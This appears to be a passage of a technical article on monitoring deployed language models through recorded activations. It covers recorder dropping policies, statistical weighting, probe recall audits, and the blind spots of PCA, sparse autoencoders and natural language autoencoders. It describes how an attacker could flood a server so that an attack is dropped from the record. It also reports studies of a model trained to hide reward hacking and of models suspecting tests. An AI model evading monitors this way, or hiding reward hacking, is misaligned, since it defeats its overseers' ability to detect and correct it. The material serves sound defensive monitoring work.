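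**Dropping under load** means recording every request until the recorder falls behind, then skipping some. The share skipped depends on the traffic, so nobody knows it in advance.

### DMI-Lib's policies

When its buffer on the GPU fills up, DMI-Lib has to slow the model down or lose data, and Yu and colleagues let the operator choose which. Under the default policy, "completeness", it empties the buffer before it lets the next forward pass start. The record stays complete and the users wait. Under the "best-effort" policy, the model carries on and DMI-Lib drops some requests from the record, in one of two ways:

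- Drop-recent discards the requests that joined the batch last. The older ones will probably finish soon, so this leaves more traces that run to the end.
- Keep-by-pattern protects requests that match a rule, for example those whose prompt starts with a certain phrase or whose ID is on a list. It drops the others first.

Before every forward pass, DMI-Lib chooses which requests to record and writes a list of them to memory that the GPU can read. The copying kernel then copies only those requests' rows of the batch. The list can change at each step without the engine having to capture a new CUDA graph.

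In Yu and colleagues' overload test, with every hook switched on, dropping requests cut the overhead from 692.0% to 55.8%. The job still took over 50% longer, so their statement that requests are dropped "without affecting inference" is not true of speed.

The operator can also switch off hooks before the run starts. With smaller sets of hooks, DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9%, compared with 27.6% to 300.2% for PyTorch hooks. For estimating how common something is, dropping sites is usually better than dropping requests, as long as the site the probe needs stays on. Dropping a site removes it from every request, so the mix of requests in the record doesn't change.

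Yu and colleagues didn't measure which requests go missing under each policy. The entries for DMI-Lib in this table are inferences from how the policies work:

| Policy | Requests it probably under-represents | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Those that users cancel or that time out because the server is slow | 1 for every request that finishes |
| Random sampling | None | Known |
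| Stratified sampling | Groups with a low sampling rate | Known |
| Trigger | Those the trigger misses | 0 for requests that don't set it off |
| Drop-recent | Those that arrive in a rush, short ones, and the opening part of long ones | Unknown, changes with load |
| Keep-by-pattern | Those that don't match the rule | Close to 1 for matches, unknown for the rest |

Drop-recent probably loses short requests because a short request may finish while it is still among the newest in the batch. A long request eventually becomes one of the oldest, but if DMI-Lib starts recording it only then, the trace lacks the beginning of the answer and the prompt, including any instruction that an attacker planted in a document. Automated attacks may also arrive in bursts and cause the overload themselves. An attacker who knew the policy could fill the server with long, harmless requests and then send the real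 attack, which would be the newest request and so the first dropped from the recording.

With keep-by-pattern, DMI-Lib is likely to drop requests that contain a new kind of attack, because the operator writes the rule with known problems in mind.

The same feature could, however, produce a random sample. If the server assigns request IDs at random, a rule that protects IDs ending in 00 selects 1% of requests, whatever they contain. DMI-Lib should rarely have to drop any of these requests because the group is small. For estimates, the operator would use only this 1% and ignore the other requests that happened to fit in the buffer. A rule based on conversation IDs instead would keep all turns of a conversation together, which matters for attacks that build up over several messages.

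### Weighting the record

Uneven sampling rates aren't a problem if the operator knows them. Suppose 1% of a server's 9,000 short requests and 5% of its 1,000 long requests are problematic. Then 90 + 50 = 140 of the 10,000 requests are problematic, or 1.4%.

The recorder keeps 30% of the short requests and 90% of the long ones. On average, it records 2,700 short requests, 27 of them problematic, and 900 long ones, 45 of them problematic. A raw count gives 72 problematic requests in 3,600, or 2.0%. This estimate is too high because the recorder keeps a larger share of the long requests, which are problematic more often.

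The standard correction, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, divides each recorded value by its inclusion probability:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of recorded requests, $y_i$ is 1 if request $i$ is problematic and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the recorder would keep request $i$. A request with a 30% chance of being in the record stands for $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ requests in the traffic. The estimate is

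$$\frac{27}{0.3} + \frac{45}{0.9} = 90 + 50 = 140,$$

or 1.4% of the 10,000 requests. The estimator has no bias because request $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages to $y_i$.

#### The cost in variance

The estimate is right on average but varies from one sample to the next. If the recorder decides about each request independently, the variance is

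$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^2\, \frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, this is $90 \times 0.7/0.3 + 50 \times 0.1/0.9 \approx 216$, so the standard error is about 15 requests, or 0.15 percentage points. Recording 36% of all requests at random would use the same storage and give a standard error of about 16, so the uneven rates do not make the estimate less precise here.

Estimates vary widely from day to day when some requests have a very small probability of being recorded. Suppose the recorder keeps only 1% of the short requests. Each problematic short request in the record then counts as 100. There is a 40% chance that the record contains none, in which case the estimated rate will be about 0.5%. With one, the estimate is about 1.5%, and with two, about 2.5%. The average over many days would still be 1.4%, but a single day's estimate is close to useless.

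*Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) describes the same problem in evaluating classifiers when the data is missing many correct labels. Weighted estimates of recall worked on some real datasets but were useless on others, and they were a poor choice when labels were very unlikely to appear in the data. An operator can avoid this problem by setting a minimum sampling rate for every group. Capping the largest weights also reduces the variance but adds some bias.

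#### When no weight helps

A request with an inclusion probability of zero never appears in the record, so weighting can't correct for its absence. Examples include requests that don't set off a trigger and, where recording requires consent, requests from users who haven't given it. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They note that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. Sampling more of their conversations wouldn't show how the chatbot treats everyone else.

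Unknown probabilities are harder to notice, because the operator can still calculate a weight. Suppose that, according to the log, a recorder under load kept 30% of the short requests, so the operator divides by 0.3 as before. But the problematic short requests came in bursts, and the recorder kept only 10% of them, which leaves 9 in the record instead of 27. Their count should be divided by 0.1. Dividing by 0.3 gives an estimate of $9/0.3 + 45/0.9 = 80$, or 0.8%, little more than half the true rate.

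Finer groups may help. If the operator also logs the time of each dropped request, they can calculate separate weights for busy and quiet minutes. This removes the bias if, within each minute, the recorder is no more likely to drop a problematic request than a harmless one of the same length. Random selection guarantees this but drop-recent doesn't, so even a small random sample is worth protecting from the dropping policy.

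### Labelling only the flagged requests

Someone has to read a recorded request to determine whether it was harmful. Since this labelling is slow, operators are tempted to label only the requests that the probe flagged. This leads to verification bias, in which the labelled requests differ systematically from the rest because the probe helped select them.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. Suppose a probe flags 5,000 requests, including 80 harmful ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests that it catches, is 80%. But if reviewers read only the flagged requests, the only harmful ones they find will be those 80, so they'll measure recall as 100%. They would also measure 100% if the probe had caught only 10. Reading only flagged requests doesn't bias precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful (here 1.6%), because precision depends only on those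 requests.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built has the same gap at the low end of the probe's scores.

#### An example from medicine

Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades, because the definitive test for a disease is often invasive and they don't want to perform it on patients who seem healthy. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through data on a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 of them also had the definitive test for coronary artery disease:

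| Scan result | Patients | Had the definitive test | Of those, had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the 200 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, the scan had been positive for 195, which suggests a recall of 97.5%. But doctors had tested 30% of the patients with a positive scan and only 3.5% of those with a negative one. A correction by Begg and Greenes applies the disease rate among the tested patients to everyone with the same scan result:

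$$\frac{1423 \times \frac{195}{427}}{1423 \times \frac{195}{427} + 1265 \times \frac{5}{44}} \approx 81.9\%$$

This is the same idea as inverse-probability weighting. Each of the five patients with a missed diagnosis stands for about 29 patients, so the result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 93%.

The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to test didn't depend on whether they were ill. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It may be false, since a doctor might order the test because a patient looked unwell. Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model that allows for such a link and got an estimate of 71.2%. The same records give 97.5%, 81.9% or 71.2%, depending on what one assumes about the untested patients.

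#### Auditing unflagged requests

The operator of a probe can avoid that uncertainty by choosing at random which unflagged requests to label. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies this design for algorithms that search medical records for a disease. Reviewers read the records of all flagged patients and a random sample of the others, and the analyst weights each missed case in the sample. In 162 simulated scenarios, estimates that ignored the sampling overstated recall by 12.9 percentage points on average, while the error with weights was about half a point.

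The method removes the bias, but a small audit still says little about rare cases. Suppose the operator labels 950 of the 95,000 unflagged requests, or 1%. The probe missed 20 harmful requests, and the chance that the audit contains none of them is about

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%.$$

The estimated recall would then be 100% again. There is also a 17% chance that the audit contains exactly one miss, which would count as 100 misses and lower the estimate to $80/180 = 44\%$. The audit can't produce an estimate between 44% and 100%, although the true value is 80%.

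The operator should therefore report a range. Tang and colleagues give an exact formula for an audit that finds no misses. With these numbers, up to 366 missed requests are compatible with the result, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 18% to 100%. (The rule of three gives a similar limit of about 300 misses.) To narrow the range to a standard error of 10 percentage points, the operator would need to label about 10,800 unflagged requests. A standard error of 4 points would require about 42,000.

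Tang and colleagues also tested the method on breast cancer patients whose records reviewers had read in full, so the right answer was known. The algorithm found 63.0% of the cancers that returned within three years. In 500 repeated audits of 125 unflagged patients each, estimates of that share averaged 65.5%, but most fell anywhere from 45% to 87%.

Stratified sampling can make an audit more efficient by looking harder where misses are likely. Neyman allocation, the standard rule, gives group $h$ a number of labels proportional to

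$$N_h \sqrt{p_h (1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the group and $p_h$ the share of misses in it. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed requests are among the 5,000 unflagged requests with the highest probe scores. With 5,000 labels to spend, the rule puts about 1,450 there and 3,550 in the other 90,000. The standard error of recall falls from 15 points to 10. Even then, most of the labels go to requests that the probe considers harmless.

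This gain depends on knowing where the misses are, so Tang and colleagues used a first round of reviews to learn this and allocated the second round accordingly. This reduced the error by about 4% in the simulations when the risk scores were highly informative, but brought no consistent improvement on the cancer data. For rare attacks, a first round would often find no misses, so a simple random audit is the safer default.

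The audit of the Ash chatbot shows the value and limits of this approach. Several of the researchers work for its developer, Slingshot AI. A language model screened every conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the chatbot's own safety classifier had missed. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing the language model's results. Six contained such signs, and the language model had flagged all six, a recall of 100% (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 100%). Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size could miss rare kinds of failure.

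Their reviewers also became overloaded. In the first 10,000 conversations, a conversation went to the clinicians if at least one of four readings flagged it. To reduce their workload, the second 10,000 needed at least three flags each. This is dropping under load, with the reviewers as the bottleneck. In the first batch, clinicians had reviewed 318 conversations with only one or two flags, which the stricter rule would have left out, and confirmed none in which a user at risk got no crisis information. An operator who raises a threshold can keep checking what it leaves out by reviewing a random sample of the cases just below it.

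### The overall detection rate

For a monitor to catch a harmful request, three things have to happen. The monitor has to read the request, the harm has to leave a readable trace at the chosen sites, and the probe has to recognise that trace. If $R$, $V$ and $F$ stand for these events, the share of harmful requests that the monitor detects is

$$P(R)\; P(V \mid R)\; P(F \mid R, V).$$

This is always true. The simpler product of coverage, visibility and recall, each measured in a separate test, is accurate only if the three are independent among harmful requests.

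Suppose there are 100 attacks, 50 of them plain and 50 disguised. All the plain ones are visible at the chosen layer, and the probe flags 90% of them. Of the disguised ones, 60% are visible, and the probe flags half of those. Coverage is 60% on average, visibility is 80%, and recall among visible attacks is 75%, so the simple product is

$$0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 36\%.$$

But the result depends on which attacks make up the 60%. If plain attacks come in bursts and the monitor reads only 20% of them, along with all the disguised ones, it catches $9 + 15 = 24$ attacks. If it reads all the plain attacks and 20% of the disguised ones, it catches $45 + 3 = 48$, twice as many, although the three averages are the same.

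The error is larger when the operator uses coverage of all traffic, usually the only coverage they know, instead of coverage of attacks. Suppose the monitor reads 95% of 100,000 requests, but the 5,000 it drops include 80 of the 100 attacks. With the same visibility and recall, the operator would expect to detect $0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 57\%$ of attacks, but the true figure is $0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 12\%$. The operator could not see the problem from the record, because the probe still works equally well on the attacks that remain.

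An operator can measure how much the choice of dropped requests matters by comparing the dropping policy with random dropping at the same rate. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a similar comparison for AI-generated labels that mark job postings as remote or not. It keeps the number of missed postings in each group but reassigns the misses at random within the group, so recall stays the same and only the selection changes. For a monitor, the operator could record everything for a few hours at reduced speed, work out which requests drop-recent would have discarded, and then discard the same number at random. If drop-recent loses more attacks than random dropping does, its selection is biased against recording attacks.

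The better solution is to make detection independent of storage. If a probe on the GPU scores every request, it can still flag attacks when the recorder drops raw activations. The operator would save the activations of flagged requests to study attacks, and those of a protected random sample of the rest to see what the probe misses.

An operator can also measure the whole chain directly by sending known attacks through the live system and counting the alarms. With 300 test attacks and a detection rate of 24%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The test attacks need to resemble real ones in their timing as well as their wording. If the operator sends them one by one when traffic is light, the recorder won't drop any of them.

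## What summaries of activations leave out

An operator who records every site, token position and request has too much data to read directly. The residual stream of the hypothetical 40-layer model alone produces 200,000 numbers per token, so an analyst has to summarize them. A linear probe reduces them to an estimate of one property chosen in advance. Analysts who don't yet know what to look for use more open-ended summaries, such as the directions in which activations vary most, a dictionary of learned features, the texts that activate a unit most strongly, or a description in English. Each method leaves out some kinds of information because of how it works, so recording more data doesn't recover them.

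### Methods that rank by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations differ most. After subtracting the average activation, it looks for the vector $u$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\mathrm{Var}(u \cdot h) = u^{\top} C\, u$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The next component maximises the same quantity among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. An analyst who keeps the first $k$ components describes each activation with $k$ numbers instead of 5,000. With two, the activations fit on a flat plot.

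Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares systems whose units don't correspond, such as a network and a brain. The analyst shows both systems the same inputs, measures the distance between each system's activations for every pair of inputs, and correlates the two sets of distances. The features that shift the activations the most have the most influence on these distances.

Both methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether that is justified. They trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer copied one of the inputs, while the hard one depended on whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network got both answers right every time on new inputs.

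To see how strongly the last layer before the output represented each feature, they fitted a regression that predicts the activation from the feature's value $f$. The share of variance that the feature explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Wf \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation minus its average and $W$ holds the fitted coefficients. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a later article addressed mainly to neuroscientists, put the figures at over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

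The network can be equally accurate on both features because its final step can give a weak signal a large weight. Suppose the easy feature shifts the activation by ±1 along one direction and the hard feature shifts it by ±0.3 along another. Weights of 3 and 10 turn both into a score of ±3, although the easy feature has about 11 times the variance. This works as long as there is little noise along the hard feature's direction.

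PCA hid the hard feature almost completely. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard one. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard feature into later components. RSA was also misleading, because a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

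#### Why the easy feature dominates

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, because networks usually learn simple features first and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

The other cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. To check whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true, it can compute "$X$ or $Y$, but not both" or "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". These methods produce different intermediate results, which spread the computation over several directions, so a regression on the final answer misses much of it. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

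Rare features also explained less variance. In another experiment, a feature present in 10% of the inputs explained less than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Rarer features have less influence on training, but there is also a purely arithmetical effect. If a feature shifts the activation by a distance $d$ and is present in a share $p$ of inputs, it contributes a variance of

$$d^2\,p\,(1-p).$$

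A feature that shifts activations by a distance $d$ contributes $0.25\,d^2$ to the variance if it is present half the time. An attack that makes up one request in 10,000 contributes about $0.0001\,d^2$, or 2,500 times less, even if the network represents it just as strongly. An analyst who runs PCA on ordinary traffic is therefore unlikely to find the attack among the top components. Running PCA on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests removes this part of the bias, but only for attacks the analyst already knows about.

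The bias isn't always toward easy features, so an analyst can't assume its direction and correct for it. With one common training method and a moderate amount of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the small networks were slightly biased toward the hard feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they had learned colour first. An analyst also shouldn't apply the figures of 50% and 5% to a language model, because they come from small networks with artificial tasks.

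#### The limiting case

Homomorphic encryption shows that visible patterns can reveal very little about a computation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces a new encrypted result, and anyone with the key can decrypt the last one to get the right answer. PCA, RSA and linear probes would reveal nothing useful about such a computation, even from a complete recording.

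Lampinen and colleagues present this as a proof of what is possible. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. Still, the example shows that a system can use information even when no simple method finds it.

#### Testing the discarded components

To find out what PCA has removed, an analyst can replay the inputs through a copy of the model, replace each activation with the version that keeps only the top $k$ components, and let the rest of the network run. If the model can no longer do a task, the discarded components contained something necessary for it. The analyst should score each task separately, because if a model that did 100 yes-or-no tasks perfectly drops to chance on one of them, its average accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.5%.

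This check covers only the behaviours in the test set, which is why Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible before interpreting its activations. Giving all directions equal weight isn't a solution either, because many contain only noise. In their two-answer network, only two dimensions of the last layer affected the output.

### What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

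Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which convert an activation into a long list of mostly inactive features, are an attempt to find more meaningful units than principal components. A network seems to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap. An SAE tries to separate them by describing each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

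Here $x$ is the activation, $z$ the list of feature strengths and $\hat x$ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero. The analyst then studies $z$ or $\hat x$, but the model computes with

$$x = \hat x + e.$$

The error $e$ contains everything the dictionary doesn't capture, and it is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in the list of features.

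The training objective itself produces some of this error. Take a feature with strength $a$ whose direction overlaps with no other. The SAE picks the $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is

$$z = \max\!\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right).$$

It underestimates the strength of every such feature and omits any weaker than $\lambda/2$. Some newer designs avoid this underestimate by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still omit the weak ones.

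Errors of this kind follow a pattern. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Random noise wouldn't be this predictable. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did, so an analyst shouldn't expect a larger dictionary to close the gaps evenly. The half of the error that a linear function can't predict may be of a different kind, and it was harder to reduce. A better search for the right features reduced it very slightly, and using features found in earlier layers reduced it more.

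A high average score doesn't rule out serious gaps. The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns vectors of 768 numbers from an image model into 8,192 features and explains 99.78% of the variance. A feature that shifts activations as much as the easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network, but appears in only one input in 10,000, would explain about 0.02% of the variance, so an SAE could lose it entirely and still reach 99.78%.

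A dictionary can also lack a concept because its training text rarely mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this. They gave an AI agent an SAE that they had trained on general text and asked the agent to find out what was wrong with the model. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model errors, the idea that connected them. It didn't reliably help the agent find the cause. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model.

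#### Measuring what the error contains

A common test of how much the error matters is to replace $x$ with $\hat x$ in a copy of the model and measure how much worse it predicts text:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\hat x}}{L_0 - L_x}$$

$L_x$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\hat x}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss added by zeroing. This figure makes the reconstruction seem better than it is, because almost any replacement gives a lower loss than zeroing a layer's activation. The average increase of 0.2 might also come from an increase of 4 on one token in twenty and no change on the rest.

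Training the same kind of probe separately on $x$, $\hat x$ and $e$ is more useful for a monitor. If the probe detects attacks well from $x$ and $e$ but poorly from $\hat x$, the SAE has dropped the information the monitor needs. If there are no labelled attacks to train on, the size of $e$ relative to $x$ can at least show which requests the dictionary describes badly. An analyst can then examine those requests by other means instead of trusting the feature lists for them.

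Leaving out information sometimes helps. Goodfire's detector for personal data worked better on real messages with an SAE than without one, perhaps because the SAE removed details that distinguished real messages from the made-up ones used in training.

### Labels based on the strongest responses

An SAE feature, like a single neuron, is only a number until somebody names it. To do this, researchers usually run many texts through the model, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look for what the top examples have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that SAE training doesn't require features to be understandable, so their meaning comes entirely from this later step.

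Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection. It is strongly active on 500 of them, all in legal contracts. It is less active on the other 9,500, and only a tenth of those are in contracts. An analyst who looks at only the 20 strongest examples will see nothing but contracts and will label the unit "contracts". But only 1,450 of the 10,000 tokens (14.5%) fit this label. The unit might respond to formal language in general, and contracts might be the most formal texts in the collection.

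Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model. They ran a large set of sentences through the model and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern was misleading, partly because any common text collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The top examples can share a property because of what the collection happens to contain. The researchers recommended using several datasets.

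A unit's top examples can also hide a second role. In Lampinen and colleagues' small network, even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one. An analyst who looked only at these units' strongest activations would probably name them after the easy feature and miss their connection to the hard one.

Each strong activation may affect the model more than a weak one, which is one argument for using top examples, but weak activations can matter more in total. If the strong activations in the example have a value of 10 and the weak ones a value of 1, the 500 strong tokens add up to 5,000 and the weak ones to 9,500. For a monitor that raises an alarm only at values near 10, however, the top examples are the relevant ones and the label "contracts" is accurate.

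#### Sampling across the range

To check a label, an analyst can divide the unit's activations into bands, from barely active to strongest, and read a few random examples from each. A simple random sample of 20 active tokens would include about three from contracts, enough to show that the label is wrong, but on average only one strong activation. Sampling every band guarantees examples from the whole range. To estimate how often the label is right overall, the analyst weights each band's results by the number of tokens in the band, as an operator weights requests recorded at different rates.

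In a stricter test, someone who has seen only the label predicts how active the unit will be on new texts. OpenAI researchers automated a version of this in 2023, using language models to write and score labels for the neurons in GPT-2. They acknowledged, and Šekrst and Geld repeat, that a label can predict well merely because it describes something that tends to occur with the real cause. Such a label may fail on different data. The new texts should therefore include some from a different kind of source, and some where only one of the two possible causes is present, such as formal letters that aren't contracts.

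### Tools that describe activations in words

Since late 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to describe activations. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes an oracle applied to a model trained to make users guess a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified both the goal and the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

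Researchers can only train an oracle on questions whose answers they know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this restriction. It works like an SAE, but uses English text in place of the list of features:

1. A first copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $d$.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $d$ and tries to produce the original activation.
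3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h(d) \rVert^2$.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise it for moving too far from that style. For three Claude models, the finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

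NLAs can reveal information that other methods miss. In the test with the hidden motive, agents with an NLA identified the cause without access to the model's training data. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess facts such as the age group of a blog's author or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

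#### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it recovered 64% of the variance. One of their NLAs, which read 12 neighbouring activations, reached about 80% with descriptions that quoted 11 consecutive tokens of the text on average. A verbalizer could therefore get much of its reward by repeating the input. They found no sign in their tests that this had made the descriptions less useful, but the reconstruction score alone wouldn't have shown whether it had.

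The training summaries also influence the descriptions. Claude wrote these summaries in response to a prompt asking what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When a description reads like a report of the model's thoughts, some of that style comes from the prompt.

#### Invented content

Some claims in a description are about the input text, so anyone can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that further training didn't reduce that share. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention.

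Activation oracles have the further problem that the question hints at what kind of answer to give. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about a memorable brand name.

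The decoder may also fill gaps from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested cases where the decoder had learned facts that the monitored model hadn't. The decoder often used those facts in its answers, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the monitored model had learned them too. They studied methods older than NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model, which should reduce this mismatch, but later training can still introduce differences.

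Claims about the model's reasoning are the most interesting and the hardest to check. One way to check them is to change the situation and see whether the descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and they tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only registered artificial wording would produce the same pattern. The descriptions therefore track some real difference between tests and normal use, but that difference may not be a belief.

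#### Omitted content

A description of at most a few hundred words can't contain everything in an activation, and training determines what goes in. Bazzani and Mossing followed their NLAs through 500 rounds of training. After the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with content that helped reconstruction more but was less useful to an auditor.

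What a description leaves out also depends on the layer. NLAs usually read one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that depth, descriptions of the Haiku model with the hidden motive mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The underlying idea appeared only in descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by letting the verbalizer read 28 layers at once.

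Further gaps arise because analysts usually describe only a sample of positions. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random positions per response. In one scenario, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed any suspicion. If a suspicion is readable at 20 of 4,000 positions, a sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can't fully explain the difference, though, because the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

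Descriptions also rarely connect causes with effects. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, a model misread a function because of its parameter names. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. This may partly explain why NLAs, oracles and SAEs all failed to improve predictions over reading the transcript alone.

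Training a model to make fewer false claims when it describes activations can also make it leave more out. Bazzani and Mossing used another language model to judge claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the original description named two wrong universities. After supervision throughout training, the description mentioned only a "likely university setting", which was true but much less informative. Supervising only a short final phase of training made claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness, but the descriptions then revealed fewer of the concepts the researchers had planted.

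#### Planting known content

To measure omissions, an analyst needs activations whose content they already know. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to a model's activations, one at a time, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned the added concept. An operator could use a replay to add the property they want to monitor at several strengths and find the weakest one at which the descriptions still mention it. A planted concept may be easier to describe than one that arises naturally, so the miss rate in real use could be higher.

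Checking whether descriptions invent a property requires the opposite test, using activations from texts known to lack that property. Bazzani and Mossing ran this test on descriptions that suggest a model has made something up. On transcripts without fabrications, about 1% of the descriptions wrongly suggested that there was one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend checking individual claims against the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because claims that recur are more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one by one and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Both findings come from claims about the input text, and nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

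## How unrecorded parts distort the inferred mechanism

Operators often want to know how a network produces a behaviour, for example whether an attention head in layer 10 drives another in layer 20. An unrecorded part of the network can make the two heads' activations rise and fall together even when neither head affects the other, so correlation alone doesn't show that the first drives the second.

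### A hidden common cause

Suppose an unrecorded unit $z$ drives two recorded units:

$$x = z + a, \qquad y = z + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ stand for everything else that affects each unit, and $z$, $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1. Then $x$ and $y$ each have variance 2, and their covariance is the variance of $z$, which is 1. This gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(x, y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.5, \qquad \text{slope of } y \text{ on } x = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = 0.5.$$

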